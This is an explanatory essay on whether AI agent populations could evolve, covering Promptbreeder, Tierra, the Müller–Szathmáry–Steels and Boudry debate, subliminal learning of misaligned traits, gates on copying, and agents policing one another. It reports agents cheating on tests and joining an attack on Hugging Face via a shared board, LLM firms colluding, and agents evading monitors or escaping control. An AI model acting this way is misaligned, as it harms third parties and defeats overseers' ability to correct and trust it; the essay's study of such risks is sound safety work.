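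Variation in AI systems can come from further training, merging models or rewriting their instructions. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* (2026) describes programs such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve the text given to a model by repeatedly varying it and selecting among the results. Another program, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. A language model can suggest changes that are likely to help, so changes to AI systems need not be random.

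An AI agent can write what it has learned into a file that later agents read, whereas most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Agents can therefore inherit traits through instructions, memory files and tools as well as through weights. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory as it works and can combine these changes with updates to the underlying model.

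The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, meets all four conditions. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests that version on programming problems. Agents that score well are more likely to become the parents of later versions. But people chose the tests, as Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), so people still decide what counts as success.

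Tom Ray built Tierra, a digital world, more than 30 years ago without setting a goal of this kind. Short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Some evolved into parasites, which saved effort by using their neighbours' copying instructions. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. Selfish elements can therefore evolve in software much as they do in genomes, although Tierra's programs were far simpler than today's agents and could not leave their digital world.

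### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armed forces would favour AIs that deceive people and gain power. According to Boudry, Hendrycks thinks competition in the AI market already amounts to Darwinian selection.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a more cautious case in *PNAS* in April 2026. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which traits count as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, AIs compete in an open environment, and their success depends only on how well they spread. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the second scenario, as in Tierra. They place most current AI in the first, but think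 that research is moving towards the second. They also name two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain the systems and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

They doubt that breeders can stay in control. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from the farm, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or get around restrictions. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), the press release for the paper, adds that a selfish replicator need not be more intelligent than its victims. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

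The researchers also warn that imperfect control over reproduction selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, cites evidence that even antibiotic concentrations too low to stop ordinary bacteria favour resistant ones. This argument applies only if the AIs that escape control keep reproducing and their descendants inherit whatever let them escape.

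### Are developers more like dog breeders?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they compare it to domestication. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* (Human Progress), Boudry explains that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders selected against aggression towards people, and AI companies similarly select for models that are helpful and obedient. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

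Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can download, copy and modify an open-weight model, and some users will select for models that evade filters or attack computers. Boudry replied that crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders. He argued that because AI breeders have different aims, all AIs are less likely to become selfish in the same way. He added that if someone breeds a harmful AI, the harm comes from that person's intentions and not from blind evolution. This is a fair point about causes, but a model bred to evade controls is harder to control regardless of who bred it.

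The two sides also disagree about whether greater intelligence makes AIs harder to control. Boudry points out that chess programs now play far better than any human and are no harder to control than before. He thinks a drive for self-preservation or dominance must come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But chess programs are weak evidence about agents that can run code and use the internet, since a better chess move gives a program no way to escape. Müller and colleagues mainly describe how AIs could gain the means to escape control, whereas Boudry asks why they would have a motive.

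In a short commentary published in *PNAS* in July 2026, Boudry called the researchers' assessment of how close the danger is "overstated". The researchers replied that, under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They also argued that breeders can make mistakes even while in control, because they can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare failures.

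The arithmetic supports them on this. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. Once it handles ten million requests a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that dog breeders have always judged animals by their behaviour, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a model, unlike a dog, can have a million identical copies at work, all with the same rare fault.

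Müller and colleagues also argued that an AI able to deceive people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire further abilities, including replication. Boudry countered that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. Companies also retrain models that they catch deceiving people. However, if developers keep the versions that pass their tests, a version that passes by deceiving them does benefit. How often this happens depends on how good the tests are.

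For now, domestication describes the leading commercial models better than an ecosystem does, because companies decide which models to train, run and retire. Both sides nevertheless want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and Boudry thinks some will probably get loose eventually. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The record of parasites is somewhat reassuring, but it may leave out hosts that died out before anyone could study them. The Cape honeybee clone shows that a parasite can keep killing its hosts for decades if something keeps carrying it to new ones.

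### Ideas that spread through shared text

Developers control agents' weights, but not everything that agents pass on. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents, running separately, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on their tests, and 700 of them joined the attack.

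The board collected more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that some projects continued through several agent "lifetimes". Agents passed on mistakes as well as know-how. Chassang describes an early agent that shared its findings along with a false belief about how its task was scored, and later agents accepted the belief.

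Goals spread in the same way. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of its work but continued because its peers were doing it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. But the messages did not persuade every agent, and at least one called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

Chassang compares this to the spread of plasmids, which can carry antibiotic resistance between unrelated bacteria, and sees a strong case that the ideas were evolving. The investigation found no sign that the agents had made full copies of themselves. Ideas were clearly copied, varied and inherited, but the evidence for selection is weaker. To show selection, someone would have to compare competing ideas and find that some spread further because of their content, not just because an agent happened to post them early.

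The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What gets copied | Source of variation | What decides which versions spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | Weights | Further training | Companies' tests and customers' choices |
| Open-weight models | Weights | Changes by many users | Many users with different aims |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | Rewriting by a language model | Coding tests that people chose |
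| Tierra | Short programs | Copying errors | Competition for memory and processor time |
| Hugging Face incident | Ideas in shared text | Agents' additions and mistakes | Which messages other agents adopt |

### Differences from biological populations

Even an AI population that evolves may not behave like a bee colony or a body, partly because identical copies need not share an interest. The cells of a body cooperate largely because the germline carries the same genes as they do. Two agents with the same weights have no equivalent of the germline, and their instructions can set them against each other, as when one negotiates for a buyer and the other for a seller. Their relatedness, measured by weights, would be 1, but this would not predict whether they cooperate. A shared goal would predict it better, and agents built on different models can have one.

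#### Planning

Agents can also plan, so an agent that understands a penalty can change its behaviour at once, or behave well only while someone is watching. Policing, by contrast, takes many generations to change how often worker bees lay eggs. A penalty also deters an agent only if it interferes with something the agent is trying to achieve. If Boudry is right that current AIs have no drive to preserve themselves, the threat of deletion will not by itself deter them, although it may if deletion would stop them from finishing a task.

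#### Inspection and editing

Developers can read what agents write, change their instructions and retrain the model that all the copies use, whereas honeybees can't read or rewrite each other's genes. A company can also send a correction to every copy it controls in one update, while the blue moon butterflies of Samoa went hundreds of generations without a suppressor. But the company first has to notice the problem, and a model's weights are much harder to interpret than its messages.

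*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a further limit on developers' control. People decide which AIs reproduce by giving them computing power, but AIs that design their own successors determine what those successors are like. Developers may therefore choose the parents without knowing what the offspring will be like.

#### Speed

AI populations also change much faster than biological ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that AIs can inherit learned improvements and borrow useful code from public libraries, so they don't have to wait for beneficial mutations. In biology, suppressors often have many generations to catch up with a selfish element, but an AI population could change completely before anyone has finished testing a defence against its earlier behaviour. Speed also helps defenders if they can update their monitors as quickly as the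 agents change.

#### Recombination

Training has no counterpart to recombination. Because recombination keeps changing which other genes a gene is combined with, the gene usually spreads best by contributing to a healthy body. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors but doesn't mix them with another model's. Merging two models does, but only when a developer chooses to do it, and nothing guarantees each part an equal chance of being passed on.

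The "parliament of genes" therefore gives little reason to expect one part of a model to suppress another. Such suppression may also be less necessary, since training normally adjusts all the weights together and no weight gains by copying itself. Some researchers worry that part of a model could learn to protect itself from training, which would be closer to meiotic drive.

#### Human welfare

Honeybees that police their colony protect the group they live in. AI agents that protect people may gain nothing comparable. Chassang explores this problem in a simulation where AI agents run farms. The agents trade hops and barley to make beer, then either send the beer to humans or invest it in expansion. Each agent follows a short list of written principles, which it revises after every round.

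A farm that sends a share $s$ of its beer to humans has only $1-s$ left to invest. Suppose 99 farms in 100 send half their beer to humans and one keeps everything. If each generation of farms replaced the last in proportion to investment, the ratio of selfish to sharing farms would double every generation, and selfish farms would be the majority after seven. In Chassang's simulation, selfish farms also quickly replaced those that simply shared their beer. He then tests whether farms can slow this change by refusing to trade with selfish partners.

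Competition between groups would not help either. In Frank's pasture model, it lets policing spread because groups with police produce more. In Chassang's model, a population of farms that shares its beer grows more slowly than a selfish one. But Chassang deliberately leaves out human control, which could reverse this result. Wheat spread across the world because it feeds people. Similarly, if people gave computing power only to AIs that benefited them, helping people would raise an AI's chances of being copied.

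### Could humans and AI evolve together?

Paul Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* considers a different possibility, that humans and AI could become parts of a single evolving unit. He writes that most present AI systems persist and change without having offspring. They can still influence human evolution by changing the conditions in which people live and reproduce. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* reports that Rainey and Michael Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's careers, access to education and choice of partners.

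For humans and AI systems to evolve as a single unit, their traits would have to be inherited together. One way would be for AI systems to reproduce independently and form lasting partnerships with humans, as the microbes that became mitochondria did with their host cells. Another would be for every child to receive an AI derived from those its parents used. Parents already pass devices and accounts to their children, but these do not yet tie a family's reproduction to a particular AI.

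Businesses might become such units sooner, because they do not have to wait for human generations. If a company stored its routines and decision rules in an AI system, people could copy that system into a new firm, which would resemble its parent. Competition could favour the firms that copied themselves most successfully, and those firms might keep only the employees who complied with the AI's decisions. Rainey warns that humans could become like mitochondria, essential to the unit but no longer in control of it. This is still speculative, and it would require stable inheritance that has not yet developed.

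### What if AI populations do not evolve?

Some of the biological lessons would still hold, because they depend on incentives or power. In the model of honest enforcement, an enforcer that cheats must lose more than it gains. That condition makes sense for any agent that responds to rewards, whether it learns from training, imitates others or plans ahead. Power matters even when agents don't learn, because an operator can stop an agent only while the operator controls something the agent needs, as honeybee workers control the larvae's food.

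If AI populations do not evolve, arguments about selection would not carry over to them. There would be no reason to expect suppressors to appear just because many agents would benefit from them, or restraint to develop because selfish groups die out. Developers would have to build these defences themselves. They would also have less reason to fear that agents would grow steadily more competitive under policing, as they do in Frank's model, or that every failed attempt at control would leave behind a lineage more resistant to it.

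However, training can produce a similar effect without reproduction. If developers penalise only the cheating that a monitor detects, a model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Shared text could have the same effect among agents whose weights never change, if methods of avoiding detection remain on a message board after operators delete the rest.

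## Can copying and inheritance among AI agents be restricted like a germline?

An animal that sets aside its germline early in development keeps changes in its other cells out of its offspring. A company that runs many copies of one model can set up a similar separation, with the stored weights as the germline and the running copies as the rest of the body. Every copy starts from the same stored weights, and whatever it picks up while working disappears when it shuts down, unless someone saves it.

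How well this separation holds depends on who may copy the model, what a new copy inherits, and which changes made during use can reach the next version. Cadotte gives the example of a coding agent that is allowed to copy itself to split up a large task. Each copy inherits its parent's instructions and working notes and can revise them. After several rounds of copying, the latest copies could be following very different instructions from the first, even though the weights had not changed.

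### Gates on copying and inheritance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to control both copying and inheritance. Their abstract, on The Living Library, proposes to "gate replication" and "treat model variants as genetic material". The Brighter Side of News explains that a gate would require human approval before a system deployed or hosted itself. The genetic material includes merged models and adapters (an adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behavior). Developers can attach an adapter to another copy of the same model, much as a bacterium can pick up a plasmid. The researchers want people to review adapters and merged models and track where they came from.

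Rana and Singh would extend these records to instructions, memory, tools and the reward models that score an AI during training. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own and have developers sign each variant so they could later revoke it. Their letter presents no data on how well such rules would work.

A restriction also has to cover every inheritance route, meaning every channel by which one agent's traits can reach later agents. The table lists the main ones.

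| Inheritance route | What later agents can receive | Possible gate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, including adapters and merges | Abilities and tendencies | Human approval and a signature for each version | Anyone who has the file can copy it |
| Instructions | Goals and rules | Only people may change them | Agents often write instructions for agents they start |
| Memory files | Facts, methods and mistakes | Delete them after each task, or review them first | Deletion loses useful learning |
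| Shared text | Methods, beliefs and goals | Separate groups and keep logs | Messages may not reveal who has influenced whom |
| Training on other models' outputs | Tendencies, including hidden ones | Record which model produced the data | Filters that check the text can miss them |

Two sets of simulations illustrate the difficulty with shared text. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral agents moved towards the opinions of persistently biased ones, and their wording became more alike. But in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), many changes of belief left no trace in what the agents wrote. Those networks had only 18 to 42 agents, so the result may not hold for thousands. It still suggests that operators should record both what messages contain and which agents have seen them.

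### Traits hidden in training data

Companies often train new models on text that older models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits with no apparent connection to the text. They published a fuller account in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation. They then trained a "student", which started as the same model without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal had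 no comparable effect.

Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. Training a model on insecure code can make it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. The researchers used such a model as a teacher and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Its student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions with no visible sign of misalignment, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time, including some that recommended murder.

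The transfer seems to require a teacher and student that started from the same or closely matched weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed traits to each other, but other pairs of different models did not do so reliably. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. If teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that takes a small step towards imitating it will almost always move partly in the same direction, whatever the data. Shared weights make it easier for one agent to pass hidden traits to another, even if they don't make the two cooperate.

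Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the channel is fragile. LoRA is a common method that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found that the effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a student model whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training and 13 per cent when given none, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model.

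These results don't contradict the proof, which covers only a single small step. Nief and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI models that showed some of the clearest effects, because the company does not publish details of its training procedure. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the basic finding but reported essentially no effect in the Ministral model.

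*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) is the most relevant follow-up for AI agents. The researchers gave a teacher agent a preference for a particular unsafe action, then recorded it doing safe tasks that did not call for it. They removed records containing suspicious keywords and trained a student on the rest, but the student still acquired the preference. The keyword filter was weaker than the checks Cloud and colleagues used, so some readable clues may have remained.

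Testing for one known trait may not be enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can also shift similar preferences in the student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a possible defence, a method that detected and prevented the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

Models can therefore inherit traits through data that shows no sign of them, though this does not always happen, so a gate cannot depend on inspecting the data alone. A developer could reduce the risk by recording which model produced the data and choosing a teacher whose base model differs from the student's. This may still fail if earlier training has made the two models behave alike. In experiments with small image classifiers, Cloud and colleagues found that matched behaviour was enough for traits to transfer.

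### How escaped copies accumulate

A gate that lets a few unauthorised copies through may seem good enough if monitors remove them quickly. Cadotte uses a source–sink model to show why it may not be. In such a model, one population keeps supplying another that would die out on its own. Let $H_t$ be the number of authorised agents in generation $t$ and $U_t$ the number of unauthorised ones:

$$H_{t+1} = aH_t, \qquad U_{t+1} = bU_t + cH_t$$

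On average, each authorised agent leaves $a$ authorised successors and $c$ unauthorised ones, and each unauthorised agent leaves $b$ successors. If $b$ is less than 1, every escaped lineage eventually dies out. But new ones keep arriving, and if there are no unauthorised agents at the start, their number after $t$ generations is

$$U_t = cH_0\,\frac{a^t-b^t}{a-b}$$

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 authorised agents and their number grows by 20 per cent per generation ($a$ = 1.2). For every hundred of them, one unauthorised copy appears in each generation ($c$ = 0.01), and each unauthorised agent leaves only half a successor ($b$ = 0.5). After 20 generations,

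$$U_{20} = 10 \times \frac{1.2^{20}-0.5^{20}}{0.7} \approx 548$$

By then there are about 38,300 authorised agents. The number of unauthorised agents settles at about 1.4 per cent of that figure and grows with it. The next table shows what happens if the company changes only one part of the system.

| Change | Unauthorised agents after 20 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 548 |
| Stop all unauthorised agents from copying themselves ($b$ = 0) | 319 |
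| Halve the rate of escape ($c$ = 0.005) | 274 |
| Keep the authorised population at 1,000 ($a$ = 1) | 20 |

In this example, halving the rate of escape does more than stopping every escaped agent from reproducing. Limiting the authorised population does far more than either, but it also limits the work the agents can do. The model assumes constant rates and unlimited room to grow. In practice, a shortage of computing power would eventually slow both populations.

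### Why tests of single agents can mislead

Lineages that shrink in isolation may grow when they meet. Cadotte imagines one that supplies the login credentials another needs to copy itself, while the second supplies computing power in return. In the model, each lineage shrinks by a quarter per generation when alone. When the other is present in abundance $x$, the first lineage's size changes each generation by a factor of

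$$0.75 + 0.75\,\frac{x}{1+x}$$

This exceeds 1 when $x$ is above 0.5. If each lineage starts at 1, their combined size after 15 generations is about 128, whereas either lineage alone would have fallen to 0.013. Cadotte also simulated individual agents reproducing at random, starting with 256 in each lineage. After 12 generations, a lineage on its own had fallen to about 3 per cent of its starting size on average. Together, both had grown nearly twentyfold on average, and both grew in all 32 runs. A developer who tested each lineage separately would therefore not have detected the danger.

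Selection can also make a safety test out of date. In another of Cadotte's examples, nine agents in ten have a 1 per cent chance of producing an unauthorised copy at each opportunity, and the tenth has a 51 per cent chance. The average is 6 per cent, below a limit of 11 per cent. But if the riskier type leaves twice as many successors, the average passes the limit after two rounds of reproduction, even though neither type has changed. With ten opportunities per generation, the expected number of unauthorised copies over eight generations is 22.3, compared with 4.8 if both types reproduced equally.

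Inherited changes can also combine to make an agent's copying rules unsafe. Cadotte constructs a case in which the rules remain safe after one change but not after a second. Testing only the original agent and its immediate successors would not reveal the problem.

### Harm by agents that leave no successors

Even a perfect gate on copying and inheritance limits only what persists. A tumour can kill an animal without passing any genes to the animal's offspring, and an agent can likewise do serious damage in one run. Cadotte illustrates this with a population that has no unauthorised copies, but in which some measure of human welfare falls by a fixed amount each generation and eventually drops below any minimum people might set.

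The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did not copy themselves, so a restriction on copying weights would not have stopped them. Cutting off their shared message board might have slowed the spread of their methods, but each agent could still have done harm with the access it already had. Developers therefore need separate limits on what an agent can do while it runs.

### The cost to useful learning

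A strict germline for AI would also discard much of what agents learn. Continual Harness, for example, lets an agent improve its own instructions and memory as it works. If developers deleted those improvements, the next agent would have to start again. Müller and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between how useful an AI is and how easily people can control it.

One compromise is to let agents change freely during a task but allow only reviewed changes into the next version. Notes saved from the task may be safer as text for later agents to read than as training data. When Cloud and colleagues had a model read numbers generated by a teacher model with a favorite animal, without training it on them, it did not acquire the teacher's preference. That test involved only one small model and simple preferences, and agents can still pick up mistakes and bad goals stated openly in the notes.

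### Openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer decide who copies or changes them. It can revoke a signature, but that has no effect on computers that don't check signatures. Cadotte notes that the companies that run servers and networks could still limit where released agents operate. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend staged releases, which would at least give developers time to find problems before the weights become public. Many modified versions of an open model also start from the same weights, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that do.

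### Do imperfect gates select for escape?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect imperfect restrictions on copying to favour AIs that can escape them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they conclude that human control must be "absolute and complete". No one has shown that such control is possible, particularly now that open weights are in circulation.

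In the source–sink example, about 3,200 unauthorised agents would have existed over the 20 generations. If one in a thousand acquired an inheritable change that let it leave more than one successor on average, about three would have done so, and any of them could have founded a growing lineage. Halving the rate of escape would halve that number, so even an imperfect gate would reduce the risk.

Removing the gate would not help, because unauthorised copies could then spread without evading anything. An imperfect gate has an advantage over an antibiotic because it can leave the authorised agents running, and they compete with escaped agents for computing power. This advantage lasts only while the authorised agents cannot change the gate. If they can, a variant that weakens it may spread within the authorised population.

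## Can AI agents police one another?

Even if developers restrict copying tightly, some unauthorised copies may escape, and authorised agents can do harm without copying themselves, so someone has to watch what agents do. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent far more messages than people could read as they arrived. Honeybee colonies avoid this shortage of monitors because the number of police grows with the colony. Policing by AI agents could grow in the same way if the agents noticed violations, could punish them and kept doing both.

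### Farms that refuse to trade

Chassang's farming simulation tests whether AI agents would police one another. Half of its 100 farms grow hops and half grow barley, so each needs a trading partner to make beer. A language model makes every farm's decisions, guided by the farm's list of principles, or constitution. Before trading, each agent can see the social rules in its partner's constitution. An agent can punish its partner only by refusing to trade, which leaves both farms without beer for that round.

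A run lasts 100 rounds. In each round, 40 farms close and new ones replace them. Farms that invest more beer in expansion are more likely to win a new farm, which inherits the winner's constitution. Each farm's constitution also has a 25 per cent chance of mutating in each round, when the language model replaces one of its principles with a new one. All the agents then revise their whole lists of principles.

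Chassang compared four starting constitutions and ran each ten times. All four tell agents to send half their beer to humans, at least when their partner also shares. Altruists trade with anyone. Enforcers refuse partners that don't promise humans at least 40 per cent. Norm enforcers also refuse partners that are not equally selective about whom they trade with. Pragmatic enforcers relax these rules when sharing becomes uncommon.

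| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

Policing slowed the decline in sharing but wasted beer. Norm enforcers rejected so many trades that they produced 23 per cent less than altruists. Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than ordinary enforcers did, but the amount was almost the same.

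These figures are averages over whole runs, and sharing declined in all four groups. By rounds 80 to 100, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions were sending humans only about 6 per cent of their beer. Most were not completely selfish, but their promises to humans had weakened, become conditional or been replaced by advice about growth and seeds. A constitution holds at most ten principles and is an agent's only memory, so notes on which seeds grow best leave less room for rules about humans. Many farms were still rejecting trades at the end, when little sharing was left to protect.

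### Why chains of enforcement unravel

Suppose farms follow three rules: they share with humans, they trade only with farms that share, and they trade only with farms that follow the second rule. No farm checks whether its partners follow the third rule, so a farm can drop it without losing any partners and may even gain some. Once enough farms have dropped it, nobody checks the second rule either, and once that is dropped too, farms can stop sharing without being refused trade. A fourth rule would only add another step, and Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is stable. Honest enforcers in the corruption game had a similar weakness, because cooperators could stop paying them without being punished.

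Norm enforcers avoid this by following a recursive rule, which requires partners to have the same rules, including this one. Dropping any rule, even the last, is then a violation. Let $s$ be the share of beer that norm enforcers send to humans and $\epsilon$ the fraction of farms that are selfish mutants. Each successful trade gives a farm one unit of beer. Norm enforcers trade only with each other, so on average they invest $(1-s)(1-\epsilon)$. The mutants can trade only among themselves and invest at most $\epsilon$. Norm enforcers therefore grow faster as long as

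$$\epsilon < \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If $s$ is 0.5, the limit is one third. When mutants are few, they rarely meet each other, so they make hardly any beer and die out.

### Repeated mutation

The norm is fragile because of the same limit. Selfish farms start winning once they make up a third of the population, but norm enforcers need two thirds. If mutations keep appearing, chance will sometimes push the population past the limit, and getting back is much harder.

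Chassang calculates the long-run result for a simplified population of $N$ farms, in which mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions. The share of time that norm enforcers hold the population is at most

$$(1-s)^{N-1}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $N = 10$, the upper limit is $0.5^9$, or about 0.2 per cent. A single selfish mutant takes over a population of norm enforcers about once in 38 attempts, while a single norm enforcer takes over a selfish population about once in 19,700.

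A larger population makes the long-run share even smaller but delays the collapse much longer. With 100 farms, the chance that one selfish mutant takes over is about four in a billion billion, so rare mutations cannot explain why sharing collapsed within 100 rounds in the simulation.

The simulation's high mutation rate is a more likely cause. Three of the ten places in a norm enforcer's constitution hold its rules about sharing and trade. Each farm has a 25 per cent chance per round of having one of the ten replaced, so about 7.5 per cent of farms would lose one of these rules in each round. Without selection, more than a third of the farms would lose at least one within six rounds. Chassang set the rate high to save time and money. A population whose rules changed less often might keep the norm for much longer.

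### Enforcing only from a position of strength

Norm enforcers do badly as a minority because they keep giving away beer and refusing most partners. In Chassang's mathematical model, pragmatic enforcers avoid both losses by trading with everyone and sending nothing to humans while they are few. They start refusing other types once they have a majority, and start sharing only when that majority is large enough to sustain it (at least two thirds of the population if $s$ is 0.5). They never grow more slowly than selfish farms, so the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time in the long run.

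The written version in the simulation is less extreme. Agents send humans 50 per cent of their beer if their partner promises to share and 30 per cent if not. They apply all their trading rules only if farms sent humans more than 40 per cent of their beer in the previous round. This constitution did best, but it changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from the experiment which changes helped. It also protects humans least when few other farms are sharing.

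The four constitutions ranked in the same order in runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Chassang also ran two versions of the simulation once each with GPT-5 mini. Pragmatic enforcers did best in both, but enforcers and norm enforcers swapped places.

All these results depend on the farms having equal power. No farm can seize another's beer or make beer alone, so every farm needs a willing partner. An agent that could grow both crops would lose nothing if others refused to trade with it, and Chassang accepts that this kind of policing would fail if production became concentrated. The simulation also does not test whether stronger agents would do most of the policing, as Frank's model predicts, or whether they would become corrupt enforcers.

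The agents' social rules are also visible, which makes policing much easier. A real agent might publish a good constitution and ignore it, deceiving other agents as a Cape worker that smells like a queen deceives other honeybees. Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge one another by their past choices.

### Policing through market prices

Judging by behaviour has its own weakness if observers make even small errors. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies an economy where people control the electricity supply and market prices police the machines. Each machine is programmed to make $h$ copies of itself and then use its remaining capacity to make goods for people. Machines with $h = 1$ replace themselves exactly and leave people with as many goods as possible.

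If buyers can see the software, they can refuse to pay for machines with a higher $h$. Firms then gain nothing from the extra copies and give such machines less electricity, so the machines cannot spread.

Now suppose that buyers cannot see the software and have only an estimate of how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to $a$ in either direction. A machine that makes slightly too many copies will usually look normal. Even if buyers destroy all of its copies whenever the estimate is impossibly high for a normal machine, its numbers grow in each generation by a factor of at least

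$$h\,G(1+a-h)$$

where $G(x)$ is the probability that the error is no greater than $x$.

Suppose $a$ is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine that makes 5 per cent too many copies is caught one time in eight, so its line shrinks. One that makes 1 per cent too many is caught one time in 200, and its line doubles about every 140 generations. Ely and Szentes prove that some small excess can always spread, however accurate the estimates are. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines and produce nothing for people.

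This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about buyers' errors and records. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1 per cent excess one time in 20, often enough to stop it. Buyers in the model also judge a machine by a single estimate. If they kept records of a whole lineage, a steady excess of 1 per cent would eventually stand out from the errors. The model does give a good reason to keep such records, because a monitor that checks each agent only once will tend to miss small violations that build up over generations.

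### Fines from an outside monitor

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put a computer program in charge of policing two firms run by language models. The firms sell the same two products and decide in each round how much of each to make. They can increase their profits by dividing the market so that each dominates one product. Earlier research had found that language models do this even when nobody tells them to collude.

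The study compared firms under no rules, firms whose instructions banned collusion, and firms that faced penalties. In the third group, the program checked the firms' output and market shares for signs of market division. It first issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm from the market. Firms could return to good standing by competing again.

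A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $p$ is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, $S$ is the size of the penalty and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra $1,000 and the program catches it four times in five, the penalty has to be at least $1,250.

Each group had 90 runs, using three language models alone and in pairs. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44 per cent with the written ban and 5.6 per cent with penalties. The small difference between having no rules and having the written ban could be due to chance, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it.

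The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, whereas perfect deterrence might have made penalties rare. It also detected collusion using much the same measures that the researchers used to score the results, so the firms may have learned to avoid the patterns that triggered fines while still limiting competition in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage such avoidance.

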